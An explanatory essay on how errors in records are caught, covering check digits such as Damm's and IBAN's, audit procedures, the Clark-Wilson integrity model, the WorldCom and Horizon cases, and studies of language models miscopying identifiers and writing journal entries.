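The pentagon code is awkward to use by hand because it needs a different replacement for each position. In his 2004 dissertation, H. Michael Damm found a ten-by-ten table that catches all single-digit errors and all transpositions of neighbouring digits without any replacements. The user starts with 0, looks up the first digit in row 0, and uses each result as the row for the next digit. The last result is the check digit. Verhoeff had described checks of this form in 1969, but knew there were at least 6 × 10²⁷ tables in which each digit appears once in every row and column, far too many to try. Damm later showed that suitable tables exist for every number of symbols except 2 and 6.

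No single decimal check digit is known to catch all single-digit errors, transpositions and twin errors, except in very short numbers. Verhoeff found three-digit codes, counting the check digit, that catch all three types. *A Permutation-Free Length 3 Decimal Check Digit Code* (Dunning, 2025) adds one that also detects any rearrangement of the digits. A four-digit code would have to contain ten three-digit codes, no two of which share a number, and Dunning knew of no such pair.

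The international bank account number, or IBAN, instead uses two check digits. To verify an IBAN, a computer moves the country code and check digits to the end, turns letters into numbers (A into 10, B into 11 and so on) and divides by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1. To calculate the check digits for account 3317 without a country code, the computer adds two zeros to the end and divides 331,700 by 97. The remainder is 57, and 98 − 57 = 41, so the full number is 331741. If a typist swaps the 1 and the 7 and enters 337141, the remainder is 66 and the check fails.

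A wrong digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of 10. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times the difference between them, times a power of 10, which is the same rule bookkeepers use to find transpositions in a ledger. Since 97 is prime and does not divide any of these changes, the check catches both kinds of error.

A second check digit helps most when the wrong number is unrelated to the right one. The check then catches the error only by chance, and any method with the same number of possible results does equally well.

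| Check | Transpositions of neighbouring digits missed | Random wrong numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 and 1, modulo 10 | 1 in 9 | 10% |
| Luhn | 1 in 45 | 10% |
| Verhoeff's pentagon codes, Damm | none | 10% |
| Modulus 11 with X | none | 9.1% |
| IBAN, modulo 97 | none | 1.03% |

### Immune errors

All these figures apply only when somebody had the right number and miscopied it. But a clerk may look at the wrong line of a customer list and accurately copy 40212 instead of 33175. The check digit can't catch this mistake, which is one of Verhoeff's immune errors, because 40212 is a real account number.

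Immune errors set a floor below which better codes cannot go. Let N be the number of errors, I the number of immune ones, and m the share of the others that a code misses. Then

undetected errors = I + m(N − I).

In Verhoeff's example of 100 errors a day, half are of a kind that check digits can't catch. One check digit misses a tenth of the other 50, or five a day. A second might reduce that share to a hundredth, but it would catch fewer than five more errors a day.

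The clearing house results make the floor look even more important. If half of all errors are immune to check digits and the others resemble Verhoeff's sample, the plain sum of digits leaves about 56 of every 100 errors undetected, Luhn's method 50.9 and the best pentagon code 50.4. Adding any reasonable check digit is worthwhile. Replacing Luhn's method with a better one prevents only about one in a hundred of the errors that Luhn's method misses, which may explain why credit cards still use a method with known gaps.

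Verhoeff didn't know the real share of immune errors, and nobody could easily have measured it, because many of them look random if you compare only the digits. A customer may have written a telephone number instead of an account number, or the two accounts may be next to each other in a printed list. Verhoeff joked that finding out would take a full-time detective. Some of the errors counted as caught in the test on the clearing-house errors may even have been immune. If 145379 was another customer's account, it would have had its own correct check digit, and none of the codes would have stopped the 89 payments.

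Check digits can be made to catch some errors that seem undetectable. Suppose two banks share many customers, who sometimes give one bank their account number at the other. If both banks use Luhn's method, the wrong number passes the check. Verhoeff suggests that such organisations use separate codes. One bank could require Luhn totals that end in 0 and the other totals that end in 1, so that a valid number at one bank is always invalid at the other. This needs no extra digits.

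Checking numbers against a list of existing accounts also catches errors, but fewer if the bank issues numbers in order. In Verhoeff's example, a bank has 600,000 customers with seven-digit account numbers. If it uses 0000000 to 0599999, changing any of the last five digits always gives another customer's number. If it scatters the accounts at random over the ten million possible numbers, only about 6% of wrong numbers belong to anyone, so a computer with the list can reject the other 94%. Even then, the check misses the error when a clerk copies an account number from the wrong line, because that number is on the list.

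### When a program corrects the number

When a program rejects a number, someone has to find the right one, so it is tempting to let the program repair it instead. Kirtland describes a ten-digit number whose two check digits make this possible. The digits must add up to a multiple of 11, and if each digit is multiplied by its position, from 1 to 10, the sum of the results must also be a multiple of 11.

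The digits of 6215033472 add up to 33, or to 187 if each is first multiplied by its position, and both sums are multiples of 11. If a typist enters 8 instead of 5 in the fourth position, the sums become 36 and 199, which leave remainders of 3 and 1 when divided by 11. The first remainder means that a digit is 3 too high. The second shows that it is the fourth digit, because 3 × 4 = 12 also leaves a remainder of 1. The program subtracts 3 from that digit to restore the right number.

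If the typist instead reads both neighbouring 3s as 5s and enters 6215055472, the sums are 37 and 213, and both leave a remainder of 4. The same reasoning implies that the first digit is 4 too high, so the program changes it from 6 to 2. It then accepts 2215055472, which satisfies both equations but has three wrong digits. Without the correction, the typist's number, which had two wrong digits, would have failed the check.

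Hamming's code goes wrong in the same way after a double error, and Verhoeff warned that any correcting program may do so when given a kind of error it was not designed for. In Kirtland's scheme, about one number in 121 satisfies both equations, so a program that only detects errors accepts less than 1% of random wrong numbers. The correcting program also accepts the 90 numbers that differ from each valid number in a single digit, which raises the share it accepts to 91 in 121, or about 75%. Verhoeff pointed out that a code guaranteed to correct every random error could contain only one number.

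The scheme doesn't correct transpositions, because they don't change the first sum, so the program can't determine which digit to alter.

A cruder repair is to recalculate the check digit. If 33715 fails Luhn's test, a program can change the 5 to a 2, and 33712 passes. The customer's €80 then goes to account 3371. Like a plug in a ledger, the new digit makes the record consistent and removes the only sign that something was wrong.

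### Identifiers written by language models

Language models now copy identifiers as clerks did, but it is hard to find measurements of how often they miscopy numbers with check digits. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 11 freely downloadable models on copying lists of long decimal numbers into a computer program. With 100 numbers, the models copied everything correctly in 909 of 2,200 attempts, and one model never failed. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 attempts was perfect.

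The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better, but the kind of failure is what matters here. The best attempt at 500 numbers contained 271 of them, and more than half of the attempts at that length contained none. Haque and colleagues suspect that many models stopped early or lost their place. A simple count would reveal the missing numbers, but check digits would not, because a missing number has no check digit to test.

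The evidence on invented identifiers is better. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, on assigning SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital records. SNOMED CT is an international list of medical terms whose codes end in a Verhoeff check digit. When the models received the phrases and had to supply the codes from memory, 14% to 19% of their answers were codes that did not exist in the edition they were supposed to use.

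Across the tests without a search tool, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke the format rules, mostly because the check digit was wrong. Random guessing would get the check digit wrong nine times out of ten. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves for Luhn's method and similar checks that, if the digits are random, knowing all but one of them still leaves exactly a one in ten chance that the number is valid. A model that remembers most of a code and guesses the rest is therefore no more likely to pass the check than one that guesses every digit. But a model that made up the first digits and used a program to calculate the last would pass every time.

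Most of the wrong answers were real codes with another meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the phrases, a nonexistent code for 14%, and an existing but wrong code for the other 41%. Checking its answers against a complete list of valid codes would have missed three-quarters of its errors. The same check would have missed about two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and about four-fifths of GPT-5.2's. These figures may overstate the models' errors, because most of the reference answers came from the researchers' own commercial software, and some of the models' choices may have been defensible.

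Born and colleagues also let the models choose each code from a list of five that a search program had found. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet then produced one nonexistent code each, and GPT-5.2 produced none. But the best of the three scored under 15% on a measure of agreement with the reference answers, while a program that looks phrases up in a dictionary scored 50%.

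## Checking records against outside evidence, 1980s to 2010s

To find the errors that totals and check digits miss, somebody has to compare the record with outside evidence. Auditors already did this in the nineteenth century. From the early 1980s, researchers studied which comparisons found errors, and in 1987 a computer scientist and an accountant turned the practice into a model of computer security.

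### Banks, customers and shelves

A bank reconciliation compares a business's cash account with the bank's records. Suppose the delivery business's cash account shows €370, but the bank statement shows €455. Subtracting the €90 rent cheque, which the bank has not yet paid, leaves €365. The remaining €5 difference is a bank charge that the bookkeeper never recorded. The bookkeeper debits bank charges and credits cash by €5, which brings the cash account to €365, the same as the adjusted bank balance.

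If the bookkeeper had entered the €540 van at €450 in both accounts, the cash account would show €455 after the €5 correction. Reconciliation would reveal the error, because the bank's balance less the unpaid cheque is still €365. But the bank statement also shows €455, so a bookkeeper who forgot to subtract the cheque would miss the error.

The outside record of a debt is in someone else's books. An auditor writes to a customer or supplier and asks whether the balance is right, a procedure called confirmation. It can reveal a wrong amount, or a purchase credited to the wrong supplier. It depends on the other firm checking its own records properly, and many don't. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) reviews five experiments in which researchers planted errors in customers' balances before sending the letters. In one,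 customers reported only 47% of the errors. In all five, customers reported more errors that overstated their debt than errors that understated it, although the researchers had planted equal numbers of each. Customers have little reason to object to a balance that is too low, such as €105 when they owe €150.

Nobody outside the business keeps a record of the goods on its shelves, so somebody has to count them. If the ledger shows €400 of stock and the shelves hold €370, the missing €30 may be due to theft, a short delivery, an unrecorded sale or a miscount. Extra goods suggest the bookkeeper left out a purchase. A count doesn't show which supplier delivered the goods or whether the business has paid for them.

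Auditors also use analytical review, which compares accounts with the figures they would expect. If rent is €90 a month, a year's rent should be €1,080, so a balance of €990 suggests a missing month. If repairs usually cost €50 a month and one month's total is €590, someone may have recorded the purchase of a van as a repair. The method is quick, but it misses errors small enough to look like ordinary changes. The expected figure also needs an independent source, because an auditor who takes it from last year's accounts will not notice an error that the bookkeeper makes every year.

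### From entries to documents and back

An auditor can start with a ledger entry and look for the invoice behind it, or start with an invoice and look for the entry, and will find different errors each way.

Suppose a business has 1,000 delivery notes, and the bookkeeper forgot to enter 10 of them. An auditor who checks all 990 entries will find a delivery note for each one and no sign of the omissions. An auditor who picks 50 delivery notes at random and looks for their entries has about a 40% chance of finding at least one omission, so even a small sample of delivery notes is better for detecting omissions than a check of every entry.

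To catch invented transactions, an auditor has to check in the opposite direction, from the entries to the invoices. If the bookkeeper records a second van that doesn't exist, an auditor who starts with the invoices will never come to that entry, because it has no invoice. An auditor who starts with the entry will ask for the invoice and find that there isn't one.

The likely direction of an error therefore affects where an auditor should start checking. In the studies that Caster and colleagues review, errors in sales and customers' debts mostly made the figures too high, while errors in debts to suppliers mostly made them too low. It makes sense to check customers' debts by starting from the ledger and looking for entries that should not be there, and debts to suppliers by starting from the documents and looking for missing entries. Even then, an auditor will miss an unrecorded purchase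 if the bookkeeper has also lost the invoice, unless a serial number, a supplier's statement or a stock count reveals it.

| Procedure | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | Omission, wrong original amount or reversal of a payment | Principle; purchases not yet paid for |
| Confirmation by suppliers | Commission, wrong original amount or reversal of a credit purchase; omission, if the auditor writes to the right supplier | Principle |
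| Stock count | Omitted or invented purchases of goods that should still be there | Purchase credited to the wrong supplier |
| Entry to document | Principle, commission, wrong original amount, reversal, compensating errors, invented entries | Omission |
| Document to entry | Omission, and most errors in the entries it leads to | Invented entries |
| Comparison with expected figures | Large errors of any class that change the figure compared | Small errors; errors within one total that cancel |

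The same applies to software that reads receipts. Hemmer and colleagues test whether every value the language model extracts appears in the receipt's text. This test runs from entry to document, so it can't detect an item that the model left out.

### How auditors discovered misstatements

Hylas and Ashton (1982) examined 281 errors that had led to corrections in 152 audits, and recorded what first drew the auditor's attention to each. In *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, Messier observed that competition for clients was forcing firms to look for more efficient audits, and that auditors would face more risk if the new audits were worse at finding errors.

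Some of the cheapest audit methods caught many errors. Caster and colleagues report that in three studies, including Hylas and Ashton's, at least a third of the corrections began with a conversation with the client's staff, a comparison with expected figures, or a look at the previous year's errors. Eilifsen and Messier reviewed this research in 2000. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) summarises its main results: most detected misstatements were in a small number of accounts, and problems with staff were a major cause.

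Austen and colleagues then collected newer data from 58 Norwegian audits of 1997 accounts. The audits produced 717 misstatements. The auditors had discovered 537 of them, and the clients had asked to correct the rest. The auditors recorded the cause of up to five of the largest misstatements in each audit, 240 in all, and the procedure that first revealed each one. The table compares these procedures with those in Wright and Ashton's earlier study of audits from 1984–85.

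| What first revealed the misstatement | Norway, 1997 | Wright and Ashton, 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of reconciliations and account details | 40.8% | 28.7% |
| Questions to the client's staff | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Comparison with documents | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Check of the arithmetic | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Comparison with expected figures | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| Expectations from the previous year | 6.9% | 21.5% |
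| Confirmations | 5.0% | not reported |
| Stock counts | 3.2% | not reported |
| Other | 0.9% | 2.2% |

In both studies, checking the arithmetic revealed less than a tenth of the misstatements. This doesn't show that arithmetic checks are weak, because the clients' bookkeepers had presumably balanced their books before the auditors arrived, so the auditors saw mostly the errors that balancing had missed.

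Auditors found 50% of the misstatements in the earlier study through questions, expected figures and the previous year's errors, but only 29% in Norway. Austen and colleagues suggest that auditors found it more effective or efficient to test details than to rely on the controls in clients' computer systems. The Norwegian study also used different audit firms, which may explain part of the change.

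The causes had changed too. In Bell and colleagues' study of 1988 audits, wrong manual calculations contributed to 39.7% of the misstatements, and missing controls to 24.1%. In the Norwegian study, where every client had at least partly computerised its accounts, the figures were 7.8% and 47.3%. A separate classification of the Norwegian misstatements attributed 21% to insufficient accounting knowledge, 17% to staff problems such as inexperience and time pressure, 15% to errors of judgement, and only 10% to mechanical errors. Computers had probably removed many of the slips that a trial balance or a second calculation can catch, though the two studies also differ in country and clients.

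Finding errors of judgement takes an auditor who understands the business. Caster and colleagues describe an experiment with planted errors. Senior staff auditors were better at finding the mechanical errors, while their managers were better at finding the conceptual ones. Both groups did poorly outside the industry they specialised in.

These percentages don't measure how likely a procedure is to find an error, because the studies include only errors that somebody found. The experiments with planted errors show how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 errors overstate customers' debts and another 100 understate them, and customers report 60 of the overstatements and 30 of the understatements (invented figures). The auditor sees 90 errors, two-thirds of them overstatements, and may wrongly conclude that most errors overstate debts.

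Caster and colleagues also warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If auditors think a client is low-risk, they may test less and so find fewer errors, which seems to confirm that the risk was low. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors, but planted errors may differ from real ones.

### Clark and Wilson's model

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they complained that research on data security had concentrated on the military's need to keep information secret and neglected businesses' need to keep it correct. The paper prompted the workshop, which took place that October.

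Clark and Wilson took much of their answer from accounting. Auditors had already applied its ideas to computers. For example, Haskins & Sells' *Internal control in electronic accounting systems* (1965) recommends that different people carry out transactions, look after assets and keep the accounts. Clark and Wilson turned such practices into general rules for computer systems.

In their model, users can change important data only through approved programs. Each program performs a well-formed transaction, meaning a change that keeps the data valid. A program for paying suppliers, for example, must debit the supplier's account and credit cash by the same amount. If a user enters something that would break the rules, the program must correct or reject it. The system also records who may run which program on which data, and keeps a log that programs can add to but not alter.

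A verification procedure tests whether all the data is valid at a given moment, for instance whether debits equal credits and no stock figure is negative. If the data passes today, and every approved program keeps valid data valid, then the data will still be valid after one program has run, therefore after two, and so on for any number. The proof that a ledger stays in balance follows the same steps.

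It also has the same limit. A clerk can use the approved program to record a van that doesn't exist, and V will still hold. Clark and Wilson therefore distinguished internal consistency, where the data satisfies its own rules, from external consistency, where it matches the world. A program can test internal consistency but can't test external consistency by itself, because computers usually have no sensors to detect what is in the warehouse. The textbook chapter *Commercial Security* points out that a business can count its stock and money and compare the totals with the data in the computer. A program can make that comparison only after somebody has done the counting.

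Separation of duties provides some of this outside evidence during ordinary work. Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived, but if a different person does each step, nobody can do this without help.

Suppose a manager orders 40 boxes, a warehouse clerk counts 38 on arrival, and the supplier bills for 40. A program can compare the three numbers and hold back the payment. It still checks only whether the records are consistent with each other, but because each number has a separate origin, agreement between them would be evidence about the boxes. It would not be if the clerk copied 40 from the order without counting.

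The rules of the Clark-Wilson model can't make anyone do a physical count, stop people from conspiring, or prevent an honest buyer and an honest accountant from sharing a wrong idea of what qualifies as an asset. Approving a program as correct also depends on human judgement, even though Clark and Wilson did not allow the person who approves a program to run it.

### WorldCom's assets

The American telephone company WorldCom hid running costs in 2001 and early 2002 by recording them as assets, and the entries still balanced. Its largest running expense was line costs, which were mainly fees for using other companies' networks. Executives wanted to report these at about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was often above 50%.

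They first reduced the reported costs by using up money that the company had set aside for future bills. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, three directors who joined WorldCom's board after the fraud became public, explain in *Report of Investigation* (2003) that little of this money was left by the end of 2000. From the first quarter of 2001 to the first quarter of 2002, the company moved $3.5 billion of line costs into asset accounts.

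On 20 April 2001 a manager in the accounting department made the first of these entries, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Other long-term assets | 629 | |
| Construction in progress | 142 | |
| Line costs | | 771 |
| **Total** | **771** | **771** |

Over the next few days, the manager moved $402 million of the $629 million to construction in progress, which brought that account's share to $544 million. The other $227 million was offset against money set aside for an undersea cable. Beresford and colleagues could find no justification for this, but debits equaled credits after every step.

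This is an error of principle, the reverse of recording the purchase of a van as a repair. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for the second quarter of 2001, but would have reported a loss of $401 million if it had treated that quarter's line costs as expenses.

Most outside evidence would have agreed with the false accounts. WorldCom had used the lines, and bank statements or letters from the network owners could only have confirmed what it had paid or owed. Comparing the reported ratio with earlier quarters would also have raised no suspicion, since it stayed at about 42%. According to Beresford and colleagues, the only consistent result of the entries was to reach that ratio. The executives had chosen the amounts to produce the figure that readers expected.

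Starting with the entries and asking for documents would have worked much better. WorldCom normally required a written authorisation for each purchase of equipment, but these "assets" had none. The manager who made the first entry received one page with amounts and account numbers, and saw nothing odd in it because entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support were common in the department.

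Two other departments, one that kept the list of equipment and one that reported spending on it, used separate systems and regularly compared their figures. The comparison might have exposed the fraud, but staff added the false assets to both sets of records by hand. Some of them knew or suspected that this was wrong, but nobody took effective action to stop it, in many cases because they feared losing their jobs. The match between the two sets of records was no better as evidence than when Florentine merchants copied the bank's entries into their own books.

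The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, argued that WorldCom had leased the lines for future customers and should not have to record the cost as an expense until those customers paid. A program that only checks sums can't evaluate such an argument, but accountants could. WorldCom's controller had rejected the same idea in July 2000 because the accounting rules did not support it, and the company's past and current auditors later agreed that the treatment was wrong.

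WorldCom's own staff eventually found the transfers. In May 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began investigating spending on equipment, according to the company's statement to the SEC, the US stock market regulator. According to a revised version of the statement, Sullivan asked her to delay the investigation until the third quarter, but she carried on. When the auditors asked the controller for support for the entries, he admitted that he had none. WorldCom announced the error on 25 June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

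### Horizon and the missing cash

At WorldCom, people relied on a false record without comparing it with documents. The British Post Office trusted its record even when branch managers' counts disagreed with it. Its Horizon computer system, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of thousands of branches from around 2000. Branch managers, many of them self-employed subpostmasters, regularly counted their cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed more than they had, the Post Office generally expected them to pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of people over such shortfalls.

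A shortfall alone does not justify that conclusion. Let W be the cash that a branch should have. If Horizon's figure is too high by r, and an amount m is missing from the till, then

shortfall = (W + r) − (W − m) = r + m.

The count gives only the sum of r and m. A £24,000 shortfall may be due to theft, a software error, or a mixture of the two.

The software did record £24,000 that did not exist at a small branch supplied from Dalmellington in Scotland. In October 2015 a member of staff there recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, so they pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch therefore appeared to have received £32,000. A third record, from the main branch, could settle how much had arrived because it showed that only £8,000 had been sent.

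More than 500 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, which had maintained for years that its Horizon software was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that errors in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on many occasions and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". Even if Horizon had made few errors, the Post Office would not have been justified in blaming the branch manager for every shortfall. To take invented rates, if software errors create a false shortfall in one branch in 10,000 each month, and thefts create a real shortfall of the same size in one in 10,000, then software causes half of these shortfalls.

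The managers could not easily find the cause or show that Horizon was wrong, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the evidence. The judgment found that the managers had limited access to the transaction data, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the managers' knowledge. In 1965 Haskins & Sells had advised companies to keep programmers away from the accounting records.

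To keep their branches open, some managers reported the cash balance Horizon had calculated instead of the amount they had counted. This plug made the two figures agree and hid the shortfall that might have led someone to the fault. The Post Office prosecuted some of these managers for false accounting. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters.

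## Language models as bookkeepers, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models on everyday bookkeeping: writing journal entries, drawing up balance sheets and reconciling accounts. Some also sorted the models' mistakes by type, so readers can work out how many the old checks would have caught.

### Entries tested by Beancount

The accounting program Beancount requires debits to equal credits in every entry. An entry lists accounts and an amount for each, positive for debits and negative for credits. If a company sells a flat for €500, for example, the entry has −500 for the flat and 500 for cash. Beancount rejects an entry if its amounts don't add up to zero or if one of its accounts is not in the ledger.

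In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* (January 2025), Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues used Beancount to mark the work of five small models that a company can run on its own computers. Three were general-purpose models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B) and two were for programming (CodeLlama 7B and CodeQwen 1.5 7B). Each model received a real company's balance sheet and had to invent a transaction that would change the company's ability to pay its short-term debts, then write the entry. The table shows the results for a sample of 300 answers.

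| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 120 | 40.0% |
| Account not in the ledger | 53 | 17.7% |
| Debits and credits unequal | 70 | 23.3% |
| Accepted by Beancount but wrong | 32 | 10.7% |
| Correct | 25 | 8.3% |

The two programming models wrote no entries, which accounts for the first row. Beancount accepted 57 entries from the other three, but an expert found that 32 (56%) were nonsensical or did not match the transaction the model had described. Passing Beancount's check was therefore poor evidence that an entry was right.

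Beancount still rejected 123 of the 155 wrong entries the models wrote, or 79%. At least 70 of the rejected entries had unequal debits and credits. The number may be higher, because Figueroa and colleagues counted unbalanced entries that also used unknown accounts only as unknown-account errors.

### From documents to a balance sheet

Today's models are far better than these, and newer tests are harder. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from imaginary businesses. Each bundle covers a month, a quarter or a year, and some of the documents are irrelevant. The model also receives the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, draw up the closing balance sheet and report whether any documents contradict each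 other.

People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them into bundles and calculated the correct answers. The main test has 710 bundles. The documents agree in 480 of them, and the other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction of one of 23 kinds, such as an invoice that charges no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. The right response to these 230 is to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

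In one bundle, a manufacturer receives a supplier's invoice for £37,480.16. The pound is worth $1.3234 on that day, so the debt is $49,601.24. By the time the manufacturer pays, the pound has risen to $1.3720 and the payment takes $51,422.78. The expected entries are:

| Debit | Credit | Amount ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Supplier | 49,601.24 |
| Supplier | Cash | 49,601.24 |
| Exchange loss | Cash | 1,821.54 |

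If a model used the later exchange rate for the purchase as well, it would record both the purchase and the payment at $51,422.78. Debits would equal credits, the supplier's account would return to zero, and cash would agree with the bank statement. But raw materials would be $1,821.54 too high and the loss would be missing. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the entry with the notice that gives the exchange rate on the invoice date.

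The expected answer may itself contain an error of principle, because it records the invoice's two lines, consulting and support, as raw materials, although both are services. The program that produced the answers checked that they obeyed the rules of double entry, and this one does. A certified accountant who reviewed 143 bundles rejected none, though a few needed minor corrections.

### Reported and replayed balance sheets

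Tumpati and colleagues compared each balance sheet the model reported with the correct one. They also had a program apply the model's journal entries to the opening balances, and checked whether the resulting "replayed" balance sheet was correct. The table shows the results for the 480 bundles without contradictions.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of the number expected |
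|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Newer models have since overtaken all six. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and the other five ran without extended reasoning, so the scores probably understate what even these models could do.

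The balance sheet calculated from DeepSeek Chat's entries was right seven times as often as the one it reported. The model often chose the right accounts and amounts but then failed to add them up, which is a clerk's error in the literal sense. An office can avoid most such errors by having a program do the addition.

The comparison would have been much less useful for GPT-5, whose reported balance sheets were correct about as often as its replayed ones. Tumpati and colleagues describe the model as comparatively self-consistent. More than half of its balance sheets were wrong, but mostly because of mistakes in the entries, which the replay repeats. Grok-4.3 had only a small gap between the two kinds of balance sheet because it wrote less than half the expected number of entries and then drew up balance sheets that mostly agreed with them.

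The harder bundles involve leases, foreign currencies and several tax rules at once. On a smaller set of bundles, 88% of the balance sheets Gemini 3 Flash reported were correct at the easiest of five levels, and none were correct at the hardest. The share of replayed balance sheets that were correct fell from 100% to 46%.

### The errors in their classical classes

Tumpati and colleagues also counted Gemini 3 Flash's individual errors in the 480 bundles. They fit the bookkeepers' classes fairly well.

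| Error in *FinBalance* | Count | Classical class |
|---|---|---|
| Right accounts and amount, wrong documents cited | 3,890 | None, since the accounts are correct |
| Missing entry | 1,033 | Omission |
| Extra entry | 584 | Duplicate or invented entry |
| Wrong amount | 202 | Original entry |
| Wrong account | 85 | Commission, principle or complete reversal |
| **Total** | **5,794** | |

A balance check on these entries would have caught none of the 5,794 errors. Each entry in *FinBalance* consists of one account to debit, one account to credit and a single amount, so debits always equal credits. Even the wrong amounts, which make up 3.5% of the errors and are the only ones that look as if they could upset a trial balance, go into both accounts equally.

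The fall in unbalanced entries between the two tests is partly a result of the format. In Beancount, the models had to write every amount at least twice and often got one side wrong. *FinBalance*, like modern accounting software, needs each amount only once. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much the models improved.

The counts can also mislead, because one class of error can mask another. The scoring program matches each of the model's entries with at most one expected entry and gives each match a single class. If an entry has both a wrong amount and a wrong citation, the program finds no match and counts one missing entry and one extra entry. If the model combines two expected entries into one, the program counts two missing entries and one extra, even though every balance may be right.

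All 584 extra entries could be halves of such pairs. There would then be 5,210 faulty entries, and up to 786 of them, or 15%, could have a wrong amount. The true share is between 3.5% and 15%. The balance check would miss all of these errors whatever the share.

The most common error, a wrong citation, is not in the classical list because it changes no balance. In the smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. The standard is strict, since an entry that cites the invoice but omits the exchange-rate notice counts as wrong. Two finance professionals who reviewed the expected citations accepted them all, but their exact ratings matched in only 72% of cases.

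When an entry cites the wrong invoice, an auditor who later checks the books can't tell at first whether the citation is wrong or the purchase never happened. Thousands of such citations make checking the entries against documents very slow.

Telling the model more firmly to cite its sources reduced wrong citations by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant papers reduced them by 26.4 points. The model apparently had trouble choosing between similar documents, much as a clerk may pick up the wrong slip from a pile.

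### Models compared with clerks

Most of the account-number errors that Verhoeff collected were single wrong digits, which check digits and repeated keying catch well. In *FinBalance*, missing entries alone outnumber wrong amounts by about five to one, and many of the wrong amounts may come from faulty calculations rather than miscopied digits.

Models also make the slips that clerks make. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) lists dropped rows, transposed digits and missing minus signs among the errors models make when turning several pages of bank statements into a table. A control total would catch most of these errors. The article gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common they were, and newer models may make fewer of them.

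Wrong accounts are rare in *FinBalance*, but that result probably depends on its tidy documents. Digits, a company that sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. According to Public Accountant, no general-purpose model put more than 70% of them in the right category. Each of those models therefore made errors of commission or principle in at least three transactions in ten, and the books would still have balanced.

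Digits had a product to sell and reported that its own system did better, but the gap between the two tests is plausible. A payment to Uber may be an employee's travel or part of the cost of serving a customer, and a bank statement usually doesn't show which, whereas the documents in *FinBalance* contain enough information to decide. Digits also found that restricting models to the client's own list of accounts reduced the errors. Beancount similarly rejects unknown accounts, but this can't help when a model chooses a wrong account that is on the list.

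The models' mistakes are more like those found in the Norwegian audits, few of which were mechanical, than those made in a punched-card office. But the Norwegian errors had already survived the clients' own checks, whereas the errors counted in *FinBalance* were in work that nobody had checked yet. A clerk's work at that stage usually contained plenty of errors that arithmetic checks could catch.

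### Fifteen rules for company accounts

A program can test other invariants besides equal debits and credits. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) tested this approach on the annual accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda altered one figure at a time, usually by between 0.5% and 20%, and ran a program with 15 accounting rules. One rule requires assets to equal liabilities plus the owners' equity, and another requires the profit in the income statement to match the profit in the cash flow statement.

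| What the alteration disturbed | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A link between two statements | 738 | 738 (100%) |
| A sum within one statement | 516 | 160 (31%) |
| A comparison with the previous year | 516 | 73 (14%) |
| A single figure, altered to test sensitivity to size | 172 | 55 (32%) |
| **Total** | **1,942** | **1,026 (52.8%)** |

The size of the alteration made almost no difference. The program caught even a change of 0.5% if one of the rules used the altered figure in a way that exposed the change, and missed a change of 20% if none did. Size mattered only when Panda let the two sides of each equation differ by more than a tiny amount. The program caught 38.6% of the errors with a tolerance of 1% and 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

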